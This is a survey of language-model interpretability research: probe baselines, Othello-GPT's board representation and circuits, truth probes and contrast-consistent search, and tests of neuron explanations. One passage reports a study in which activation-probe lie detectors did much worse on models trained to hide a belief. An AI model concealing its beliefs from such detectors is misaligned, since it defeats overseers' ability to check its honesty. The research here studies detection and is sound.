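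As of June 2024, more than a year after Nanda's post, the abstract and conclusion of *Emergent World Representations* still described the board representation as nonlinear, and the paper did not mention the mine/theirs labels.

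## Comparing published probe scores with what the input already reveals

Li and colleagues' random-weight baseline is a poor measure of how much of the Othello board can be worked out from the list of moves alone. A random network scrambles the moves, so a probe trained on its activations can miss information that is easy to get from the moves.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tests four published probing results against a more direct baseline, the best prediction one can make from simple features of the input. The paper is an October 2026 preprint by one independent researcher who used coding agents for part of the analysis, so its numbers deserve some caution until someone else reproduces them.

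### Floors and ceilings

Garg places each probe score between two reference points. The floor is the best score that anyone could reach from a chosen set of simple inputs. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. If T is the property the probe predicts, O the simple inputs and I the full input, then

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

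Var(T) measures how much T varies overall, and E[Var(T | O)] measures how much it still varies, on average, for someone who knows O. Both reference points are on the scale of R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for. Always guessing the average gives an R² of 0 and perfect prediction gives 1. For categories such as black, white and empty, Garg uses accuracy instead. The normalised score is then

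(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The normalized score is 0 when the probe only matches the floor set by the simple inputs, 1 when the probe reaches the ceiling, and negative when the probe falls below the floor.

Garg first tried the method on small transformers trained to combine the results of several imaginary scientific studies, a task simple enough that both reference points can be computed exactly. On a noisier set of studies, the R² of a probe for one key quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the noisier studies contained less information. The normalised score barely changed (0.78 before and 0.82 after), so the lower R² did not mean that the network's representation had got worse.

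For the published probes, Garg had to estimate the floor. He trained several kinds of predictor on the simple features, using the same training examples as the probe, and kept whichever did best on held-out examples. He could not estimate a ceiling for the language-model probes, because predicting where a town is from its name takes knowledge of the world that the training examples don't contain. He therefore set the ceiling to 1, the highest possible value. The normalised scores are too low if the true ceiling is below 1, and too high if a better predictor would raise the floor. Garg therefore treats them as approximate, and when a probe's score is close to the floor, he compares the score with the floor directly.

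### The Othello board

The highest possible probe score in Othello is 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg ran Li and colleagues' released network on 1,000 new random games and sampled eight positions from each. He trained his own probes instead of reusing the published ones. The linear black/white probe scored 0.74, the nonlinear one 0.89, and the linear mine/theirs probe 0.99.

He used three sets of features for the floor, each adding to the one before. None of them accounts for discs changing colour. The table gives the floor for each set and the normalised score of each probe above it.

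| Features | Floor, black/white | Linear probe, black/white | Nonlinear probe, black/white | Floor, mine/theirs | Linear probe, mine/theirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Also whether one of the last four moves was there, who made it, and the distance to the latest move | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Also whether anyone has ever played there, who did, and how long ago | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

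The richest feature set amounts to the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. It correctly identifies nearly all the empty squares and gives the right colour for 64% of the discs, because many discs still have their original colour. Its overall accuracy is 0.80, so the linear black/white probe scores (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30. The probe's accuracy is therefore no evidence that the network computes which discs have flipped. The linear mine/theirs probe recovers 92% of the gap between its floor and a perfect score. The features leave out only the flips, so that gap is what the flips contribute.

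The probe's score of −0.30 is partly an effect of comparing a linear probe with a more flexible predictor. When Garg also restricted the floor to linear predictors, the black/white floor dropped to 0.76 and the probe's score rose to −0.07, about level with the floor. When he added the network's activations to the placement features in a linear probe, accuracy changed by −0.001 with black/white labels and rose by 0.18 with mine/theirs labels. The linear black/white probe therefore adds nothing to what disc placement already reveals under either comparison.

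This barely affects the original claim, because Li and colleagues had presented the linear probe as a failure and relied on the nonlinear one. The 45% for the nonlinear probe matters more to the claim, but it comes from Garg's own probe, which he trained on only about 4,700 positions per square. Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe got 98.3% of squares right, which gives about 0.91 in the same formula, close to the mine/theirs result. The two figures come from different test positions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the low score is due more to the size of Garg's training set than to the network.

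A baseline is relevant only to what a probe can read from the activations, so the evidence that the network uses its board representation still comes from the editing experiments.

### Where places are

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of places from the activations of Meta's Llama-2 language models at the last token of each name. They also trained probes to predict dates for historical figures, entertainment titles and news headlines. They reported high R² values as evidence that the models represent space and time.

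Names can reveal locations, though. Some of the inputs included the state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", and spelling often hints at the country. Garg's floor uses only counts of the two-, three- and four-character strings in each name. He compared it with the published probe scores, using the released names, labels and train-test split, and checked that his setup matched the original by rerunning one probe (R² of 0.218, against the published 0.219). The table gives results for the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2.

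| Names | Floor | Probe (7B / 70B) | Normalised score (7B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.54 |

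The claim holds for the world and the United States, where spelling accounts for half to two-thirds of the raw scores but the probes recover most of the rest. For New York City, spelling alone predicts about as well as the larger model's probe and better than the smaller model's. A probe can do worse than spelling because the vector at the last token doesn't have to preserve every detail of the name. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models may form a map of the city, since the largest model did best. The larger model might instead be better at picking up the borough names and numbers in the strings. In their own tests, probes trained without one borough placed its locations only slightly better than chance, which already gave reason to doubt that the models form such a map.

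The claim about dates held up best for entertainment, where spelling is a poor predictor of date. This may be partly because no creator appeared in both the training and test sets, so a predictor could not reuse what it had learned from a creator's other titles.

### Who the user is

Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained linear probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model. They took the probes' success as evidence that the model represents its user internally. Their data were conversations in which a language model played a user with a given attribute.

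Garg trained classifiers on the words and character strings of the released conversations, which number between 2,900 and 4,500 for each attribute. The original team used reading probes, which work on activations after a prompt that asks the model about the user. It also used control probes to steer the model, and these work on activations at the end of the user's message.

| Attribute | Floor | Reading probe | Control probe |
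|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The text explains nearly all of these scores. Every reading probe scores within the floor's margin of error, and every control probe scores below the floor. The normalised scores are of little use here because so little room remains above the floor that a difference of one or two points changes them drastically.

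The clues are in what the simulated user writes, since a classifier that saw only the user's messages did equally well. Some of them are also quirks of the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the classifiers on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested them on conversations written by Llama-2, accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. The probed model may still have an internal picture of the user, but the conversations were meant to reveal the attribute, so the probe scores could be the same without one. Testing the claim would require conversations whose wording doesn't give the attribute away.

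### Whether a statement is true

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported that language models represent the truth of a statement along a linear direction, and that a probe trained on one set of statements also works on others. Their statements say, for example, which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means or which of two numbers is larger.

Garg's classifiers used only words and character strings, and on most of these sets they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. On the two sets that compare numbers, they reached 99% and 97%, so training and testing a probe on those sets shows very little. Training a probe on one set and testing it on another is a better test because the wording changes.

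| Trained on | Tested on | Floor | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The top two rows strongly support the claim. A probe trained only on number comparisons sorted true translations from false ones with 97% accuracy, and nothing in the wording could have helped it. The bottom rows support the claim much less. A larger first number makes a statement true in the "larger than" set and false in the "smaller than" set, so a classifier that learns this rule from one set gets every statement in the other wrong. The 13B probe got 93% of them wrong, which suggests that it had learned the order of the numbers. The probes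 transferred reliably only when their training set included both a type of statement and its opposite.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had run into the same difficulty a few months earlier in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt a method by Azaria and Mitchell (2023), who trained small neural networks to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. Azaria and Mitchell gave them access to the code and datasets, which contain thousands of short statements about animals, companies, scientific facts and other topics. The method worked well at first on a larger model, LLaMA 30b. Probes trained on all the other topics and tested on scientific facts were right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer.

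Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on negated versions of the same facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored a little under 20%, so these probes performed between that score and chance. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere.

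Marks and Tegmark got much better results on negations, perhaps because their training set paired each city statement with its negation, whereas the other study's 550 negations were a tiny share of more than 16,000 statements. The two studies also used different models and types of probe, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

### Truth probes trained without labels

Probes like these need people to label the statements, so they can't go beyond what people already know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way round this called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and collects the model's activations on both. It then subtracts the average activation for the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, does the same for "No",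 and rescales the results, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. Finally, it trains a linear probe p to give each text a probability of being true. Writing x⁺ and x⁻ for the activations on the two texts, the training minimises

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is small when the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when one of the probabilities is near 0, which stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a network other than its knowledge would fit this pattern.

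Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can minimize the contrast-consistent search (CCS) loss. Let h be 1 for questions with the property, such as mentioning an animal, and 0 for the others. For a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, the first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the second is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0. So a probe that detects animal questions gets the best possible score without tracking truth. They also proved, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that any probe has a counterpart with the same score that gives any chosen set of answers. Both theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may never find them.

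To see what training does find, the team, mostly from Google DeepMind, ran experiments on three of the datasets and one of the models, T5-11B, that Burns and colleagues had used. They added a version of T5 trained to follow instructions and DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They also tried two standard methods that don't use the logic of negation. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, and k-means splits them into two clusters.

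In the simplest experiment, CCS, PCA and k-means all did well at telling positive film reviews from negative ones, using Chinchilla with ordinary prompts. When the team added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text, accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%. PCA and k-means now sorted the texts by the added word. So did many of the 50 CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

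A more realistic version added a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, who "thinks it is positive" or "thinks it is negative". All three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Another version left out Alice's opinion of the text but described her as someone who dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes matched her wrong answers on company texts while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answers.

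The instruction-trained model was harder to distract, and the effect was clear only after Alice repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may be detecting whether the word Alice used matches the word at the end of the text, rather than her opinion.

The team also found problems without planting artificial distractions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, the probes on Chinchilla were more accurate when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally. A method that detects what a model knows should not depend on such wording, and without labels nobody could tell which prompt to trust. The differences were less systematic on the other two models.

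CCS and PCA also agreed with each other more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Farquhar and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Scott Emmons, who calculated from the original paper's results that PCA was 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. Most of CCS's accuracy therefore seems to come from the pairs of texts, and very little from the formula about probabilities. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), this is because subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, the final word, and CCS in effect assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

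The accuracy that Burns and colleagues reported on ordinary prompts stands, and pairs of contrasting texts may still be useful for studying a model. But the argument that a probe fitting the formula must have found the model's knowledge no longer holds. Levinstein and Herrmann reached a similar conclusion about CCS, arguing that a consistency requirement alone can't guarantee that a probe has found truth. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* also reported that CCS failed to generalise on LLaMA 30b.

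Probes trained with labels have continued to perform poorly when the test changes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes. Across 31 models of very different sizes that were prompted to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to hide a belief, both probes did much worse. A method that reads the model's written reasoning still worked, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but partly because Cooney had confirmed the hidden beliefs by looking for them in that same reasoning.

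## How the Othello network computes the board

Probes and edits showed that Othello-GPT holds a board in its activations and uses it to choose moves. Neither method explains how the network computes that board from a list of moves. It might follow a general procedure, as a person with a real board would, and for each move place the disc, look along each line for trapped discs and turn them over. Or it might apply many narrow rules, each about a few squares, which together give the right board nearly every time. Either kind of network would score about 99% on a linear probe and switch to the right moves after an edit.

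*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak and a strong sense of "world model". In the weak sense, the state of the world can be decoded from a model's activations. The strong sense also requires that the model's representation be coherent (one consistent model rather than many local fragments), drive behaviour, and support generalisation to new situations. The editing experiments show that the Othello network meets the behaviour requirement. Several teams analysed the released network's internals to find out whether its representation is coherent.

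### Empty squares, flipped discs and the end of the game

The network's easiest task is to work out which squares are empty, since the list of moves shows this directly. Nanda and colleagues showed that attention alone performs most of this computation. They multiplied each move's encoding by the weights of the first layer's attention heads to get the vector a head writes into later positions when it attends to that move. They then measured the cosine similarity between this vector and the probe's "empty" direction for the same square, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for exact opposites. The similarity averaged −0.862 over the 60 squares, so the "empty" direction means roughly "no move here". A probe distinguished empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before the first layer's attention heads and 98.9% just after them.

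Colours are harder, because one move can flip discs in several directions. The same team found that the network also linearly encodes which discs the latest move flipped. Because few discs flip on any one move, they scored their probe for flipped discs by F1 instead of accuracy. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of flagged squares that flipped and recall R is the share of flipped squares that the probe flagged. The probe's F1 rose from 74.8% at the start of the network to a peak of 97.1% five layers later.

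To test whether the network uses this record, they chose a disc that had just flipped and subtracted its "flipped" direction from the residual stream. If it does, the network should then predict moves as if the disc had kept its old colour. The edit reduced wrong and missing moves from an average of 1.686 per position to 0.486. Editing the disc's owner directly had a stronger effect, removing nearly all the errors.

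Nanda and colleagues had not expected to find a record of flips. A person updates the board by applying each move's flips to the previous board, but a transformer can't loop like this. At one update per layer, a full game would take about 60 layers, and Othello-GPT has eight. They called the record a hint about how the network builds the board and left the rest as an open question.

They were also surprised to find that the network often had the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the board. If it worked out the board and then read the moves off it, the board should be complete first. They compared the earliest layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right with the earliest at which the network's own output step, applied to the unfinished stream, ranked all the legal moves highest. From about move 30, halfway through the game, the moves were often right before the board was, and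 this became more common as the game went on. Requiring only 90% of the squares, or only the squares that make each move legal, gave a similar result.

The network's internal board still affects its predictions late in the game, although a shortcut may be enough by then because there are fewer empty squares and each is more likely to be a legal move. Editing a disc after move 30 reduced the errors from 1.988 to 0.112. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for legal moves, or that it makes a simple guess in the early layers and refines it with the board later. The probes also become less accurate near the end, and the team couldn't tell whether the network computes the board less accurately because shortcuts are enough, or uses shortcuts because the board is hard for it to compute. Either way, computing the board first and then the moves is only part of what the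 network does.

### The "bag of heuristics" report

In summer 2024, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues worked with Nanda in a training programme. Their interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), argued that the network computes the board with many independent rules, each confined to a small part of the board.

Their main method, direct attribution, uses the linear mine/theirs probe to trace the board state back to single neurons. If a is a neuron's activation, w its output vector and v the probe's direction for "B4 is theirs", the neuron changes the probe's reading for that state by a(w·v). Calculating this for each neuron shows which squares it affects and in which direction. Between layers 0 and 4, the team found that the reading for a square often moved towards one state and then back. This would be expected if the network adds up rules that are usually right but sometimes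 wrong.

The worked example is neuron 421 in layer 1, which pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. "Theirs" refers to the opponent of the player about to move, who has just played A4 and would own these discs after a capture along that line. The rule doesn't need to check D4 because it is a centre square and always holds a disc. Neuron 377 in layer 0 enforces the condition on B4 by suppressing neuron 421 unless B4 was played before A4.

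The rule checks that B4 and C4 hold discs but not whose they are. It therefore misfires when one of them still belongs to the player about to move, and the network then needs more layers to reach the right state. The neuron doesn't apply the rule elsewhere on the board.

To study how the network gets from the board to legal moves, Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. Each pattern is a line of the opponent's discs with an empty square at one end and one of the mover's own discs at the other. They treated each neuron as a detector that is on when its activation exceeds some threshold, and compared its output with the patterns present in 60,000 positions. For 610 neurons, they found a group of patterns, all making the same move legal, that the neuron detected with an F1 above 0.99. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of all the patterns.

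The ablations support this reading only weakly. Removing such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and changed the probability of other moves by only 0.03%. The effect is specific but small, as one would expect if several neurons cover the same move. In the last layer, removing them raised the move's probability by 15%, so the neurons there lower the probability of legal moves. Lin and colleagues guess that this comes from training on random games, where the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability.

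The network also has neurons that respond mainly to the move number, whatever the moves were. The move number helps the network predict the next move because nobody can play in a corner during the first few moves, but it has nothing to do with the rules of capture.

The report's title is stronger than its conclusion. The team described the bag of heuristics as their best guess and could not rule out a single succinct algorithm running alongside the rules. They traced only one rule for colours in detail.

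### Whether local rules can amount to an algorithm

Some readers replied in the comments that a transformer of this size may have no better option, because all positions go through the layers in parallel. If the board at every position is complete after layer 5, the computation for move 20 can read the finished board for move 19 only from layer 6 onwards, which is too late to help complete its own board by layer 5. A component that works out flips therefore has to use half-finished information, which in Othello-GPT seems to mean information that is probably right.

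The same commenter doubted that rules in relative terms, such as "look along any line from this square", would save anything. The network has to check every square in one pass, so it would need a copy of the check for each one anyway. Another commenter, who had tried to work out the best method for this architecture, thought the network was probably close to it.

A further comment questioned whether rules and algorithms exclude each other. A program that checks for legal moves in a loop becomes many separate local checks when spread over parallel hardware, and a person who saw only the checks would find no algorithm in them. In circuit complexity theory, which studies fixed arrangements of logic gates, a family of circuits counts as one algorithm if a single program can generate all of them. For Othello-GPT, the test would be whether a short description generates the network's list of rules.

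The 2024 report doesn't establish whether the network's rules have a short description, which is a more useful question than whether the network uses rules or an algorithm. Neuron 421 works only for one set of squares, but a general rule computed in parallel would also use a separate neuron for each set of squares. A better test would be to check whether the mirror-image squares have neurons with the mirror-image rule. If most of them do, the rules have a short description. If the network has a rule for one side of the board and uses a different method on the other, "bag of heuristics" is an accurate description.

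Computation at earlier positions seems to matter for the board. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compared ordinary training with "myopic" training, which optimizes the computation at each move only for the next prediction, not for later ones. Probes found much less of the board in the myopic network. But that network was also less stable in training and never matched the ordinary one's performance, and both were smaller than Othello-GPT.

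### Fitting a rule to every neuron

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for rules in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. Two of the team had worked on the 2024 report. For each neuron they fitted a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activation through a chain of up to four yes-or-no questions about the state of any square, the latest move, or the discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%).

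They then replaced these neurons with their trees, layer by layer, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the neurons, or fixing them at their average activation, made the predictions much less accurate, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute.

The team also ran a finer test of the individual rules. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, for example one along a diagonal and one along a row. They set to zero the neurons whose trees responded to one of them, the target pattern. If the trees are right, this should make the network worse at predicting the move when the target pattern makes it legal, and have little effect when the other pattern, the control, does. The results for the 12 squares around the centre were poor, so the team also reported averages without them.

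| Effect of the ablation | Target, all 60 squares | Control, all 60 squares | Target, 48 outer squares | Control, 48 outer squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in the move's probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Average drop in the move's logit | 1.61 | 0.72 | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

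The abstract describes the effect as "approximately 5-10 fold" stronger than the control. That ratio holds only for the stricter thresholds on the 48 outer squares, a selection the team made after seeing the results for the others. Over all 60 squares, the ratio is between two and four, depending on the measure. Even on the outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two-thirds of cases. Singh and colleagues conclude that the neurons implement their rules and that the network can also predict the same moves in other ways.

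Some of those other ways may be more general than the trees can express. Singh and colleagues cite Jim Maar (2025), who identified circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next across the whole board. They describe these circuits as not rule-based, and a method that fits a separate tree to each neuron would miss them.

A thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found a different pattern in a separate network for 6×6 Othello. Instead of neurons, it used transcoders, which replace a layer's feed-forward part with a larger set of rarely active features. Decision trees matched 58.1% of the features in layer 0 almost perfectly (F1 above 0.99), but only 1.8% in layer 5, whereas Singh and colleagues found their rule-like neurons mostly in layers 5 and 6. The two results don't contradict each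 other, because the units, thresholds and networks all differ, but they show that the measured share of a network that follows rules depends heavily on how one divides the network up.

### The structure of the board representation

None of this weakens the finding that the network represents the board, and later work has made that finding more precise. Singh and colleagues tested whether the network holds a second copy of the board. They trained a probe after layer 5 (99.4% accurate), deleted the directions it used, and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was right 33% of the time, no better than a random guess among three states, so they found no second copy in that layer that a linear probe could read.

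A standard set of probes treats that board as 192 unrelated directions, one for each of the three states of each of the 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether the directions have common parts. Their probe learns a vector r for each square (52 numbers), a vector f for each state (2 numbers), and a linear map that turns the residual stream into a 52×2 matrix B. The score for "square s is in state c" is then

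score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

This probe also reaches 99% accuracy, with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. Compressing the ordinary probes to the same size with a generic method gives 85% accuracy, so the saving comes from treating squares and states separately. Edits through the new probe left almost no errors, even when the team changed several discs at once.

The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of a square's nearest vectors belong to squares that touch it. The number of rows and columns between two squares accounts for 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are. When Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards, the figure was 24%, so part of the geometry comes from the probe and the statistics of the game. They say they are not claiming that Othello-GPT computes with such products or keeps separate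 spaces for squares and colours. The result gives a more orderly description of the representation but does not explain how the network computes it.

### Illegal moves

If a network follows general rules, its activations might also differ when a move breaks them. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, tested this on the released network with three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping any pieces, and playing a move that only the other player could make. A linear probe trained on the activations at each move distinguished legal moves from illegal ones with 89% accuracy. A probe that also had to identify the kind of violation was 78% accurate.

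They also tried a detector that needs no labels, based on how much the activations after layer 5 change from one move to the next. These changes tend to be smaller than usual after an illegal move. The detector gave a random illegal move a higher score than a random legal one 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. This rose to about 75% when they measured the changes in a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

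The probes and the detector both did worst on moves to occupied squares, even though these are the easiest violations to spot from the list of moves, since they repeat an earlier entry. The network was trained only on legal games, so its training did not reward checking whether the moves it receives are legal, and Cao and colleagues may be detecting the disturbance caused by an unfamiliar input. They did not intervene on the activations and left the causal question to later work.

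The network also played 1,000 games by itself, drawing each move at random according to its predicted probabilities. Every move was legal in 885 of them, or about one illegal move in 500 overall. Errors are more common in unusual situations, such as after a pass, which the list of moves doesn't mark. Garg found that the network's top prediction was legal in 99.94% of positions overall but in 98.67% of those after a pass. A program that applied the rules of Othello would handle passes correctly. Othello-GPT may make these errors because it keeps track of turns partly by counting moves, since some of its attention heads alternate between odd and even moves.

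Whether a network's board is coherent also depends on its training data. Cao and colleagues summarise a study by Vafa and colleagues (2024), who compared a network trained on random games with one trained on championship games. When different openings led to the same board, the championship network would predict a move after one opening but not after another. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The network trained on random games, whose rules Lin and colleagues called a bag of heuristics, passed these tests and so meets a demanding behavioural standard for a coherent world model.

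## Testing the released neuron explanations on new sentences and by intervention

Researchers could read the board from Othello-GPT's activations and change its moves by editing them. OpenAI's neuron explanations came with much less evidence, mainly their simulation scores. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, BlackboxNLP workshop, 2023) tested the published explanations in both ways. The observational test checked whether a neuron is active on the text that its explanation describes. The intervention test changed the neuron's activation and checked whether the model's answer changed to match.

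### Turning an explanation into a testable claim

An explanation such as "years between 2000 and 2003" refers to years, but a language model processes only strings of text. Huang and colleagues therefore treat an explanation as the set of all strings that refer to the concept, including "2001" and "the year before 2002". That set is infinite, since there are always more ways to describe a year, so they approximate it with a short list and add strings from outside it, such as "pizza". For a neuron a and an explanation E, the claim they test is that, for every string q in the test,

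a(q) > 0 if and only if q is in E

where a(q) is the neuron's activation on the string. If a string spans several tokens, they take the highest activation among them.

An explanation can fail this test by being too broad, too narrow, or both. It is too broad if the neuron stays inactive on strings the explanation covers, such as "2001" (the team calls this a Type I error). It is too narrow if the neuron also activates on strings the explanation leaves out, such as "pizza" (a Type II error).

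The team tested only explanations that OpenAI's own method rated highly. About 1,700 neurons in the released data have a simulation score of at least 0.8, which is roughly 0.6% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and Huang and colleagues drew 300 of them at random. For each one they built two sets of sentences:

- To find strings that the neuron ignores, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence around each.
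- To find strings that the explanation leaves out, they searched a large collection of text for tokens on which the neuron was active, kept the surrounding sentence, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those tokens fitted the explanation.

They checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid. Most of the mistakes concerned spelling, because GPT-3.5 has no direct access to the letters inside a token. For explanations about spelling, they used a small program instead. They also threw out sentences where the explanation was too vague to give a clear answer.

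### How often the explanations were right

On average over the 300 explanations, the neuron was active in 64% of the sentences containing the concept in its explanation (precision), and 50% of the sentences that activated it contained that concept (recall). These averages give an F1 of 0.56. Explanations about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a higher precision (0.78) than the rest (0.62).

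As a baseline, the team paired each explanation with a randomly chosen neuron, which gave an F1 of 0.00. The explanations therefore contain information about their neurons, even though they are often wrong.

They also tested groups of neurons, since several neurons in a layer often have similar explanations. For each explanation, they took the N neurons whose explanations were closest to it in meaning, trained a linear probe on their activations to detect the concept it describes, and compared it with a probe trained on N random neurons.

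| Neurons used | F1, random neurons | F1, neurons chosen by explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no probe | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| 1, with probe | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 2, with probe | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 4, with probe | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 16, with probe | 0.69 | 0.73 |

With 16 neurons, the advantage over random ones shrinks to 0.04. Huang and colleagues suggest that by then they had included most of the relevant neurons. The high score for random neurons means that a probe can detect a typical concept from almost any 16 neurons in the layer.

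Among these 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so a neuron that OpenAI's method scored at 0.95 was no more likely to have an accurate explanation than one at 0.82. The score may still be useful over its whole range, because all 300 neurons came from a narrow band at the top, where a correlation is usually weaker than it is overall.

### Two neurons whose labels were partly right

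GPT-4 explained one neuron as "days of the week". The neuron was active on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a regular music class, but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping. Looking at the errors together, the team found that the neuron was consistently active on the names of internet platforms, such as Google and Facebook, after the word "on", and that the days it ignored did not follow "on". The explanation was too broad, because the neuron ignores many mentions of days, and too narrow, because it responds to other words after "on". GPT-4 may have made this mistake because the passages it saw contained many phrases like "on Monday".

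GPT-4 explained another neuron as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differ in one adjective, such as a pandemic with a "negligible" impact on the economy and one with a "drastic" impact. The neuron's activations had much the same distribution on adjectives meaning "large" as on those meaning "small". The neuron seems to respond to how big or important something is, at either end of the scale, while GPT-4's explanation covered only the small end.

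The team inspected 100 explanations that were too narrow and found at least six in which the neuron also responded to the opposite of its supposed concept. In most of the others, the inputs that the explanation missed were unrelated to it but formed a coherent group, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons.

### Swapping a neuron's activation between prompts

A neuron can be active whenever a year appears without the model using it to answer questions about years. Huang and colleagues tested for this with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching in which the concept in question dictates exactly what the new answer should be. In their illustrative example, the steps are:

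1. Choose a template whose answer depends on the concept and that the model always completes correctly, such as "The year after Y is".
2. Run the model with one value, say 2000, and store the neuron's activation. This is the source run.
3. Take the same template with another value, say 2023. This is the base prompt, and the model's normal answer is 2024.
4. Run the base prompt again, but replace the neuron's activation with the stored one and let the rest of the network compute as usual.
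5. Check the answer. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should now be 2001. If it is still 2024, or something else, the neuron doesn't control the answer in this task.

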